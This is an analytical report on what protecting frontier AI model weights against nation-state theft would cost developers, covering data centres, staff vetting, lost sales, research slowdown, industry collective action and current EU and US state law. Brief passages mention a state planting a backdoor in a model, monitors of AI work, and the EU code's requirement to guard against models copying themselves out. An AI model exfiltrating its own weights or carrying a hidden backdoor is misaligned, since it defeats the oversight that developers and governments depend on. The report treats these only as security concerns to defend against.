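Nobody has published a full estimate of what it would cost to protect an AI developer against nation states. The developer would have to spend more on buildings, hardware and staff, and would also face lost sales, slower research and delay. Rough public figures exist for buildings and hardware, but estimates of the rest have to rely on lists of restrictions and some arithmetic. For the largest companies, losing time would probably do more harm than spending the money, because a model's lead over its rivals typically lasts only weeks.

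### Buildings and hardware

The closest thing to a public estimate comes from Nevo, first author of RAND's 2024 report, who thinks full-scale SL5 data centres would cost "tens of billions" of dollars. He proposes that the American government own them and run them with private partners, much as it runs its national laboratories.

Much of that money might go on computers that a developer needs anyway. *Compute at Scale* (2023) put the price of a system with eight leading Nvidia chips at about $325,000 and its power capacity at 10.2 kilowatts. One megawatt is enough for about 800 chips, which cost about $32 million, so the chips for a one-gigawatt data centre would cost about $32 billion without any special security. These are 2023 prices and exclude storage, networking and the building. An ordinary data centre of that size already costs tens of billions of dollars, so Nevo's figure can't be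 treated as the extra cost of security. The SL5 Task Force's draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, contains no prices.

Annual costs give a better idea of the possible scale. According to theCUBE Research, a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs about $8.5 billion a year in Epoch AI's model, with servers making up 60% of that and energy about 7%. If protection against states raised the price of servers by 10% and of everything else except energy by half (both percentages are invented), the data centre would cost about $1.9 billion more a year, an increase of just over a fifth.

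A company as large as Google could afford to close the gap. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, so even a $30 billion project would be about 4% of their combined budget. Anthropic and OpenAI are not among the four, and they rent much of their computing power, so they would have to persuade the companies they rent from to build to a stricter standard, or build their own facilities.

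The Task Force borrows its rules for rooms from American intelligence facilities, but the price of a secure office would be a poor guide to the price of a secure data centre. The draft requires walls, floor and ceiling to form a continuous barrier, which openings for power, cooling and fire suppression must not break. A data centre needs more of these openings than an office because its AI chips use enormous amounts of power and produce heat that has to be removed. The nearest equivalent in chip making is the American government's Trusted Foundry programme. The Task Force thinks the programme could supply some components, but private companies can use it only when they work for the government.

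A developer could start smaller, with the pilot facilities Nevo suggests, which would run finished models but not train them. These facilities could also house a model in an emergency, if it turns out after training to need protection. They would cost much less than protecting a whole training cluster, but a thief could already have taken the weights during training.

### Staff

The Task Force's draft affects nearly everyone at a company, including people who don't work with the weights. Employees with only basic access would fill in a background form modelled on the one the American government uses for security clearances. The third of the draft's five sensitivity levels adds a requirement to report foreign contacts and limits on second jobs, the fourth adds a requirement to give notice of travel, and the fifth adds restrictions on what people may do after they leave.

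The payroll cost seems manageable. Keeping two people with top-level clearance in a protected area around the clock would take 336 hours of work a week, which is 8.4 full-time jobs, or perhaps ten after allowing for holidays and illness. Escorts for visiting technicians would add more, but a company with thousands of employees could afford several such teams.

Losing researchers could cost far more, and nobody seems to have estimated how many would leave or never apply. AI companies recruit worldwide, but the draft leaves open how to screen staff in foreign offices and people who aren't American citizens. It also questions whether the monitoring it calls for is feasible in states with strict privacy and employment laws, such as California and Illinois. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in California. Nevo thinks new screening may require exemptions from employment law, and he sees the rules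 for nuclear power as a precedent.

Protecting research methods would probably drive away more people than protecting weights. A developer can restrict access to weights to a small group, but the limits on remote work and travel that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe would apply to the researchers with the best ideas, whom competitors would most like to hire. Fewer researchers would leave if competitors had the same rules, because those who disliked the rules would have fewer places to go.

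### Products and markets

A developer can't sell a model over the internet from the Task Force's isolated network, and if it put a second copy on ordinary servers, a thief would steal that copy. Until somebody builds the sealed device that RAND described, the developer has to choose between selling each model and giving it SL5 protection.

A developer could protect only its newest model and wait to sell it until rivals had one as good. Open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones, so four months is a reasonable guess at the wait. But according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the median model to lead Epoch AI's index of overall capability since February 2024 has done so for only about seven weeks, so a model held back for four months would usually go on sale after a competitor's better one. The developer would still have customers, but it might have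 to charge them less.

RAND doubts that standard cloud services can meet SL4, so a developer might have to withdraw its best models from Amazon, Google and Microsoft until those companies built something more secure. Selling abroad could also become harder, because some customers require that they be served from computers in their own country. The developer would need another protected building there, with local staff whom it may not know how to vet.

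No developer has published an estimate of the sales it would lose. The Task Force expects a growing share of a model's economic value to come from its use inside the company as AI gets closer to automating research, so the lost sales should matter less over time. A developer would still need income to pay for its computing power in the meantime, and older models might not bring in enough.

### Slower research

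SL5 would slow researchers down in many small ways. The draft bans interactive coding next to the weights, as well as wireless devices, cameras, microphones and video calls in protected areas. It offers one speculative solution for training a single model at several sites, in which the sites train separately and someone carries encrypted drives between them once a day to combine the results.

Security can also use up computing power. If a developer ran monitors like OpenAI's on an isolated network, and they used about a fifth as much computing power as the work they monitored, the developer would have fewer chips left for research.

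Isolation also hampers researchers more as they come to depend on AI tools, because they lose any tool that runs outside the network. An AI developer can deal with this better than most companies because it can run its own models inside the network.

The burden on a developer may depend heavily on how early it starts the work. A forum post, *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO* (chief information security officer), argues that a company that waits until security is critical will have to force its engineers to use whatever it can put together quickly, which would hurt productivity much more than starting early. This is plausible, but the post provides no measurements.

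### Anthropic's secure research environment

Anthropic has come closest to measuring the loss, through a project whose successive versions appear in *Previous goals* (2026), its archive of goals it has completed or changed. In February 2026 the project, then called "Mock Secure Research Environment", was one of several candidates for research on extreme security. Anthropic wanted each project it chose to produce a working answer to the main open questions within six months. On 2 April it announced that it had chosen this one and a project on detecting tampering.

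Anthropic planned to simulate, at very small scale, how its most important work would look under extreme security and how much productivity would be lost. The simulation would include isolated networks, a few "green lines" for limited remote connections, and matching physical controls. The first phase, due on 15 May, was to list the necessary components and do a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines. Anthropic would decide what to do next within two weeks of finishing that phase, and warned that it might give other work priority after seeing the results.

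The developer postponed the first phase to 30 September in favour of "Leveling up across the board", explaining that faster progress on general security would do more for safety. It doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, but it based this only on initial discussions and still wanted to complete the first phase to reach a better-founded view.

The postponement is some evidence of how much staff time the work takes. Anthropic evidently didn't have enough security staff to do both at full speed, even though the first phase was only an inventory and an analysis. Preparing for SL5 therefore takes people away from defences that would help against today's attackers. More money might not fix this quickly if suitable engineers are scarce.

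On 19 October Anthropic reported that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the goal. It had built prototype environments and was running workloads in them to test how much they reduced productivity. It had also examined the systems that would take longest to adapt for isolated operation, and had begun putting the controls from its inventory into production. It had prioritized other work over matching physical controls.

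Anthropic published neither a productivity figure nor the analysis of costs and timelines it had planned for the first phase. It may have both, or the tests may still be running. The update describes where most of the effort went but doesn't include test results.

A figure from these prototypes would probably be too low for SL5 as a whole, because it would leave out escorts, the two-person rule, the time staff spend getting in and out of protected rooms, and the effect on hiring. But first prototypes are often clumsy, and engineers might remove some of the delays after a few months of use. Anthropic could most usefully publish separate figures for training, experiments and ordinary coding, so that a developer could start by isolating the work that isolation disrupts least.

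Anthropic also plans to run models in isolated environments "in the near future", which suggests that isolating some finished models is practical sooner than its doubts in May implied. Isolating the training of new models and the daily work of research staff is much harder, and Anthropic hasn't said whether it still doubts that this is feasible within one or two years.

The tampering project was a more complete success. Anthropic built a prototype that checks whether answers come from a particular set of weights, and it works on the systems that serve Claude. Anthropic now signs all the text its models exchange internally, which has exposed one rare and harmless fault. This is an example of a new security measure that Anthropic could add to running systems within about six months, though it doesn't stop theft.

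### How far a slower developer falls behind

Without a measured figure, one can only calculate how large a slowdown a developer could tolerate. Suppose strict security slows its research by a share *s*, while a rival that started at the same point continues at full speed. After a year the developer has made 12 × (1 − *s*) months of progress, so it is 12*s* months behind. The last column of the table shows how long it would take to lose a seven-week lead (about 1.6 months).

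| Slowdown | Months behind after a year | Months until a seven-week lead is gone |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6 | 32 |
| 10% | 1.2 | 16 |
| 13% | 1.6 | 12 |
| 25% | 3.0 | 6 |
| 50% | 6.0 | 3 |

With a slowdown of about 13%, the developer would lose its lead in one year. At 10% it would still be slightly ahead at the end of the year, while at 25% the lead would be gone after about six months.

The median time at the top of the index has been seven weeks since February 2024, and The Decoder counts 17 changes of leader since then. Epoch AI found longer leads for GPT-4 (about a year) and OpenAI's o1 (a little over three months). A developer with a lead like o1's could slow its development by about 25% for a year without losing that lead.

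The figure is only a rough measure of a company's lead, because it tracks how long a single model stays on top. A company can stay ahead for longer than that by replacing its own best model. OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro between February and April 2026, and each scored higher than the one before (155.9, 157.9 and 161.3). Time at the top also depends on when rivals release their models. The scores themselves are uncertain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which scored 161.0 in June, was too close to GPT-5.5 Pro for the index to show reliably which was better.

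#### What would change the result

The calculation assumes that progress slows as much as researchers do, but progress also depends on computing power, so the loss would be smaller. If Stein-Perlman's ratio (staff working ten times faster make progress three times faster) also held for small changes, a 25% loss of staff productivity would slow progress by about 13%. The developer would then lose about 1.5 months of progress a year instead of three, which is just under the break-even point. This adjustment wouldn't reduce the loss from measures that restrict the chips themselves, such as a ban on training across several sites.

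The effect of a slowdown also depends on which other developers accept it. If every American developer slowed down equally, none would fall behind the others, and the relevant comparison would be with China. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. A seven-month lead would last more than a year at any slowdown below about 58%, and a four-month lead at any slowdown below 33%. But the loss accumulates. At a 25% slowdown, American developers would lose six months in two years, which is most of the average lead.

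A developer that served fewer customers would lose sales but could use the spare chips for research. If security slowed its research by 10% and the extra chips sped it up by 12%, the two effects would roughly cancel out (0.90 × 1.12 ≈ 1.01).

The calculation so far has left out the risk of theft. Suppose a developer is seven months ahead of a foreign state and would lose that whole lead if the state stole its weights. If better security cuts the yearly risk of theft from 50% to 10%, the expected loss falls from 3.5 months to 0.7. The 2.8 months saved would offset a slowdown of up to about 23% over the year. These risk figures are invented, although 10% is within the range that Greenblatt's standard allows.

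A 20% slowdown would set a developer back 2.4 months a year. That is less than the 2.8 months the security measures would save against the foreign state, but more than the developer's seven-week lead over other developers. The measures could therefore be worthwhile for the United States but still put the company behind its competitors.

Automated research makes a given lag matter more, but it doesn't change the break-even point as long as rivals speed up too. At twice today's pace, a developer 1.2 months behind would lack progress that now takes 2.4 months. Security measures might also slow automated research less than human research, because AI systems don't need escorts and aren't affected by working in a windowless building. They would still have to wait for approval to run new code next to the weights.

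### The cost of waiting

A developer that refused to automate research until it had SL5 would lose far more time than one that worked more slowly. Even on the most favourable of the Task Force's dates, SL5 would begin about 17 months after Anthropic declared its threshold met, more than ten times as long as the median model stays at the top. A developer working 10% more slowly would take about 14 years to lose 17 months.

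Anthropic recently decided to start training its next model about six weeks late, partly to set up better-protected computers. That is about as much delay as a 12% slowdown would cause in a year, which is close to the break-even point. The decision shows that Anthropic will risk most of a typical model's lead for safety and security, but not that it would accept a 17-month wait, which is about 12 times as long.

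A developer can avoid most of the wait by preparing while it continues its research. Nevo recommends that the United States do this in a national effort over two to three years. He argues that creating the option of SL5 does not in itself slow AI progress, because nobody has to use the tools until they are needed. His argument seems right for shielded buildings and secure chips, but less so for security engineers, as Anthropic's postponement shows.

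Construction is unlikely to be the slowest part. *Compute at Scale* found that builders using the best practices typically complete large data centres in under a year, and that lower security requirements speed up the work. Stricter requirements would presumably slow construction, but secure chips would still take longer. A developer that builds a data centre now without shielding or secure chips may have to replace much of the site before it can reach SL5 there.

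The final switch to the protected network could also delay research. The Task Force allows up to six months for it, and a developer that stopped all research for the whole period would lose that time. It would lose much less if it moved its projects one at a time, as OpenAI did when it tightened its controls in August 2026. But some of OpenAI's work was still paused after 11 days, and those controls were much less demanding than SL5.

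## Why developers promise less than independent plans ask

A developer that pays for nation-state protection on its own loses time to its rivals, while most of the benefit goes to other people. These two problems explain why developers promise less better than any doubt that states want their models. The need for government help is a good reason not to promise SL5 but a weaker reason not to promise SL4. Independent authors would not have to pay for the measures they ask for, but Anthropic, which would have to pay, recommends something similar for its whole industry. The main rules in the European Union, California and New York don't explicitly require developers to protect their models from nation-states.

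### One secure developer among several

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the post announcing the February rewrite, explains why the company no longer promises to protect its models from states on its own. Anthropic thought its higher safeguards "might prove outright impossible to implement without collective action". It had expected this difficulty from the start, but had hoped the danger would be obvious and governments would help by the time its models needed such safeguards. Instead, its tests left it unsure whether models had crossed the thresholds, and American politics shifted towards competitiveness. Anthropic could have kept the promise by defining ASL-4 to be easy to meet, but it thought this would go against the spirit of the policy.

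Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, puts more weight on the race between companies. In February Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the old ASL-4 thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect the weights from states by then without pausing development, possibly for years, or prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be similar. He expects some companies close behind Anthropic to treat a pause as an opportunity, and thinks the pause would probably help them raise money and recruit. He adds that the old policy was never quite unconditional, because Anthropic had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't keep to similar ones.

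Google DeepMind also relies on a related argument, that one company's security achieves little while thieves can steal from the others. Suppose three developers have equally good models, and each has an 80% chance of losing its weights to a state in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.2<sup>3</sup>, or 99.2%. If one developer cuts its own risk to 10%, the chance is still 1 − 0.9 × 0.2<sup>2</sup>, or 96.4%. The table extends the calculation to the other two developers.

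| Developers that have cut their risk to 10% | Chance of at least one theft | Improvement from the latest one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.2% | – |
| One | 96.4% | 2.8 points |
| Two | 83.8% | 12.6 points |
| All three | 27.1% | 56.7 points |

Each developer does the same work, but security at the last developer to act is worth 20 times as much as security at the first. A developer that cared only about the public could therefore reasonably refuse to secure its models first but agree to do so if the others did too.

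Real thefts would not be independent. If a state's methods work either on every poorly protected developer or on none of them, the chance of a theft is 80% whether or not one of the three improves its security. A state that can't steal from one developer may also try harder to steal from the other two. Both possibilities make acting alone look even less useful than in the table.

The calculation's main weakness is that it also assumes the models are interchangeable. If the protected developer is ahead, its security cuts the chance that a thief gets the best model from 80% to 10%, and stealing from the others yields a weaker model. With the typical lead of about seven weeks, that model is only slightly weaker, so the thief is hardly worse off, at least at today's pace of progress. The thief loses more when the best model automates research and its developer never sells it, because competitors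 may have nothing like it to steal.

If this argument explains the gap, we would expect developers to make their promises depend on one another, promise more when they are ahead, and ask for rules that bind everyone. Much of the evidence fits. Google DeepMind says its recommendations need the whole field to adopt them, OpenAI can lower its safeguards if a competitor's are weaker, and Anthropic promises to delay its work in some cases if it has a clear lead. However, Google DeepMind's rules don't become stricter when it is ahead. Anthropic's lobbying also fits poorly. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed rules for all large developers in its *Advanced AI Framework*, but the proposal doesn't specify a security level. A company held back only by its competitors could have asked the government to require SL4 of everyone.

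Karnofsky doesn't expect voluntary coordination to get the industry from the top row of the table to the bottom, because he thinks some competitors would not reciprocate. If he is right, promises that depend on other companies will rarely take effect, and moving everyone together would take a law or a government programme.

### Private costs and public benefits

A developer might spend too little on security even if it had no competitors. Nevo points out that a company bears only a fraction of the harm when someone compromises its systems. If a foreign state hides a backdoor in a model for use in a future war, the developer's profits don't suffer in peacetime.

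As an invented example, suppose a theft would cost the developer $5 billion and everyone else $95 billion, and that security measures costing $10 billion a year would cut the yearly risk of theft from 50% to 10%. The measures would prevent an expected loss of $40 billion a year, four times their cost. Only $2 billion of that loss would have fallen on the developer, so it would be $8 billion a year worse off if it paid for them, even though society as a whole would benefit.

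If this explanation is right, developers will adopt measures that are cheap or protect their income, and put off those that slow research or sales. They have roughly done so. Anthropic writes that it put its ASL-3 safeguards in place "at reasonable costs", while it postponed its work on isolated networks. Karnofsky openly favours weighing risk reduction against "business pain". He says he doesn't value profit for its own sake, but thinks that expensive measures with small benefits provoke a backlash, distract safety staff from better work and tempt people to follow the letter of a rule and ignore its purpose. His reasons may be sound, but a company that acts on them will stop well short of SL5 while SL5 is expensive and the danger is uncertain.

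Developers sometimes give up more than narrow self-interest seems to require. OpenAI paused valuable research in August, and Anthropic put off training its next model by about six weeks. Both companies may gain from a reputation for caution, so these decisions don't rule out self-interest as the motive. They suggest that a developer will accept a delay of weeks for the public's benefit, but waiting for SL5 would take a year or more.

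Competition discourages developers from spending on protection, and so does the fact that other people get most of the benefit, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap each explains. One test would be whether a developer with a long and secure lead buys the protection, as it should if competition was the obstacle, or still holds back because most of the benefit goes to others. No company has recently had such a lead, so there is no recent case to check.

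### What only a government can supply

Anthropic supports its case with RAND's statement that reaching SL5 would probably require help from the national security community. This is a good reason for a company not to promise to reach SL5 on its own. But RAND's statement was only about SL5, and the promise Anthropic withdrew was probably closer to SL4.

Governments have information and technology that a company can't simply buy. Some of the best information about foreign spies is classified, and company staff need clearances to see it. According to Nevo, the American government has in the past declined to share some of its technology for making hardware tamper-resistant.

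The public record suggests that the lack of government help is only part of the reason developers promise less. If it were the main reason, they would promise whatever they could achieve alone and ask governments for specific help with the rest, and they have done little of either in public. Anthropic and Google DeepMind recommend SL4 for the industry, but neither has identified the parts a company could achieve alone and committed to them. In its June framework, Anthropic suggests trials of security testing by government agencies "as the field matures". It doesn't ask the government to vet developers' staff, and the intelligence sharing it proposes mostly concerns biological weapons and the misuse or distillation of models. The companies may be asking for more in private, and some of their security staff have helped the SL5 Task Force.

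### Whether developers doubt the threat

Anthropic's statements contradict one possible explanation, that developers promise less because they expect states to show little interest, or to become interested only later. In its June framework, Anthropic calls weights and training systems "high-value targets, including for sophisticated state actors", and adds that a model isn't safe to deploy if someone can steal it. The company doesn't think the danger is remote either, since its leaders expected in February that models might soon reach the old thresholds.

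The other two companies have given less evidence. OpenAI didn't discuss weight theft when it explained how it had prepared for Astra, which could mean that it worries less about theft or prefers not to discuss its defences. Google DeepMind accepts that states might want a model that is good at cyberattacks, but doesn't think stronger security would be worth the cost.

A developer can also believe theft is likely and still think its security staff should prioritize other work. Karnofsky isn't sure that weights are the most important thing to protect. He worries that Anthropic's push for ASL-3, with its emphasis on limiting outgoing data, took effort away from many small, unglamorous improvements that would help against a wider range of attacks. In February he also thought the catastrophic risk from existing systems was not high, and it isn't worth spending billions of dollars to protect a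 model that can't do much harm.

The evidence on harm is ambiguous. Anthropic's models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. It supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results didn't settle whether the risk was high. Such studies take so long that developers have more powerful models by the time the results are ready. A company in this position can't easily convince its staff, its investors or the government that a large sacrifice is justified.

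This milder doubt fits Anthropic's behaviour for most of 2026 quite well. It became harder to maintain in November, because the company declared that it had met the threshold for automated AI research, one of the two points at which it recommends roughly SL4 for the industry.

### Independent authors don't pay

The people who ask for SL5 won't lose customers or researchers if a company adopts it, so they are likely to ask for more than a developer would, and people are likely to become less demanding when they join a company. Karnofsky's career is consistent with that. In 2023 he worked with METR on the idea of policies that tie safeguards to capabilities, and assumed that companies would object to anything they couldn't achieve. He joined Anthropic full time in January 2025 and the next month began pushing for what became version 3.0.

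His own explanation is that he learned how rigid commitments work in practice. He saw that people couldn't make useful plans for goals as distant as ASL-4. He also felt enormous pressure to conclude that models were below the thresholds, because crossing one could have forced Anthropic to stop. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable judgments as a result. This is useful evidence that an outsider would not have had, but it is also what one would expect from someone who now shares the burden of meeting such commitments.

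Aschenbrenner and Ladish moved in the other direction, publishing their demands for very strong security after leaving OpenAI and Anthropic respectively. They presumably knew roughly what they were asking of a developer, but no longer had to provide it. Cases like these can't show how much people's positions came from what they had learned and how much from what they had to gain.

For automated research, Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 to the industry and describes an outcome that seems to need SL5. The gap between independent plans and developers' plans therefore also exists within Anthropic's policy, between what it recommends and what it promises. This is a better test of whether outsiders ask for strong security only because they don't have to pay for it, since in that case a developer should disagree with them about what safety requires. Recommending a standard for everyone is less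 of a burden than adopting it alone, but Anthropic would have to meet the standard too if governments made it law.

Independent planners don't pay for the protection they ask for, but that isn't evidence that their standard is wrong. People who live near a chemical plant don't pay for its safety valves either, and they may still be right about how many it needs. Not having to pay probably better explains other features of the independent plans, such as how little they include about what a developer should do if protection is late.

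### A national sprint

Nevo's proposal would address the problems of cost and government help. He wants the White House to coordinate a five-part national sprint so that the United States can adopt SL5 if it needs to.

| Part | What the government would do | Main agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Examine the code that AI companies rely on, rewrite insecure parts and develop mathematical proofs that software is correct | The NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the defence research agency DARPA |
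| Hardware | Share protection against tampering, fund secure chips and clusters, and trace where components come from | The National Science Foundation, DARPA and the Commerce Department |
| People | Develop better screening, advise on access controls and set up ways to report threats | CISA, with counterintelligence and AI standards agencies |
| Facilities | Study whether SL5 data centres are feasible, build pilots and then build at full scale | The Defense and Energy Departments |
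| Security operations | Attack important AI systems in realistic quarterly exercises and share intelligence about foreign threats | The NSA, Cyber Command, the CIA and other intelligence agencies |

Taxpayers would fund much of the research and probably the pilot facilities. The government would own the full-scale data centres. Nevo describes their construction as a joint public and private project but doesn't specify how the two sides would split the cost.

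Public funding makes sense if most of the benefit goes to the public. In the invented example above, a subsidy of just over $8 billion a year would be enough to make the protection worthwhile for the company. Shared tools would also help several developers, which matters because most of the improvement in the three-developer calculation comes from protecting the last developer.

Even with the sprint, a developer that moved its research into a government data centre would work more slowly than a competitor that stayed outside. Nevo leaves open whether the government should require developers to use the tools, reward them for it or let them choose. If developers can choose, each still has a reason to wait for the others to adopt the tools first.

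### Anthropic's policy framework

Anthropic's June proposals would bind every large developer but leave each to pay for its own security. They would cover companies that train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Each would have to run a security programme "robust to external and insider threats and scaled to the consequences of compromise".

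The developer would describe this programme publicly in general terms and give a government agency the details on request. It would regularly test its defences, including those protecting algorithmic secrets, and tell the agency what kinds of weaknesses it found and whether it had fixed them. Outside evaluators with sensitive access would also need suitable security. The developer would have to report any theft of a covered model's weights within 15 days of discovering it.

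A regulator could read the requirement on consequences as a duty to stop states from stealing a model that automates research. It could equally accept something close to ASL-3, because Anthropic doesn't define how much security a given consequence requires. The reference to insiders is at least broader than ASL-3, which excludes sophisticated insiders.

Enforcement is another weak point. Anthropic suggests that an agency might fine developers or stop them from deploying further models. Its list of violations that could justify this includes missing reports, inadequate independent evaluation and a finding that deployed models pose a significant catastrophic risk. Weak security isn't on the list, so an agency could act on it only if an assessment found that it made deployed models pose such a risk. Amodei has more recently said he wants governments to block training as well as deployment, which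 would go further.

The framework would still help with the collective-action problem, because a developer could invest in security knowing that its competitors had at least some duty to do the same. It would help more if it specified a security level.

### What the law requires now

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can follow it to comply with binding duties in the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires a company that signs the code to define a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers its measures should stop. Those attackers must include outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders, and "other expected threat actors", given what the company's models can do now and are likely to do later. The code therefore covers states only if the company expects them to attack. A developer that has publicly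 called its weights a target for states would find it hard to claim that it doesn't expect such attacks.

The code is also more specific about security measures than the other two rules. Companies have to keep a register of every copy of their unreleased weights, encrypt stored copies, check the backgrounds of people who might get access and limit how much data can leave through interfaces to the weights. They should use confidential computing "as appropriate". They also have to guard against models copying themselves out and check training data for tampering. A company can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same purpose. It must then explain to the EU's AI Office how its security meets the goal, including how far it follows guidance such as RAND's report. Many of these measures resemble those in RAND's SL3 and a few resemble those in SL4, but a company could adopt them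 all and still be unable to stop a state from stealing its weights.

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) is mainly about disclosure. Its fullest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. These developers must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against "internal or external parties". That wording is broad enough to include foreign intelligence services, but the law sets no standard for how well the security has to work. A developer could comply by describing protection only against criminals and then providing it.

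Developers in California must report a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A state that secretly copied a model and used it for research would cause neither, at least at first, so a developer that discovered the theft would have no duty under this provision to report it. Anthropic's proposed definition is similar but leaves out this condition, so it would make such thefts reportable.

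New York's RAISE Act is now nearly the same as California's SB 53. The governor signed it in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley. The original bill was more demanding. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) praised it for requiring reasonable cybersecurity protections, whereas SB 53 required developers to describe theirs. A reasonableness requirement might have let a court ask whether a developer should have done more to stop theft by states.

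According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the amended act imposes the same duty on unreleased weights as California's law. Enforcement starts in January 2027. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, but the definition of an incident quoted in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* again leaves out thefts that injure nobody. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of what they were, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. These fines are tiny compared with the cost of protection against states.

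Both state laws make developers' existing promises more binding without giving them a reason to make stronger ones, and may even give them a small reason to promise less. A developer has to follow the framework it publishes, so one that promised SL4 and missed it could face a penalty it would have avoided by promising only basic security. This doesn't explain Anthropic's retreat, because Karnofsky began pushing for the change seven months before California passed its law, and Anthropic uses a separate compliance document to meet such requirements.
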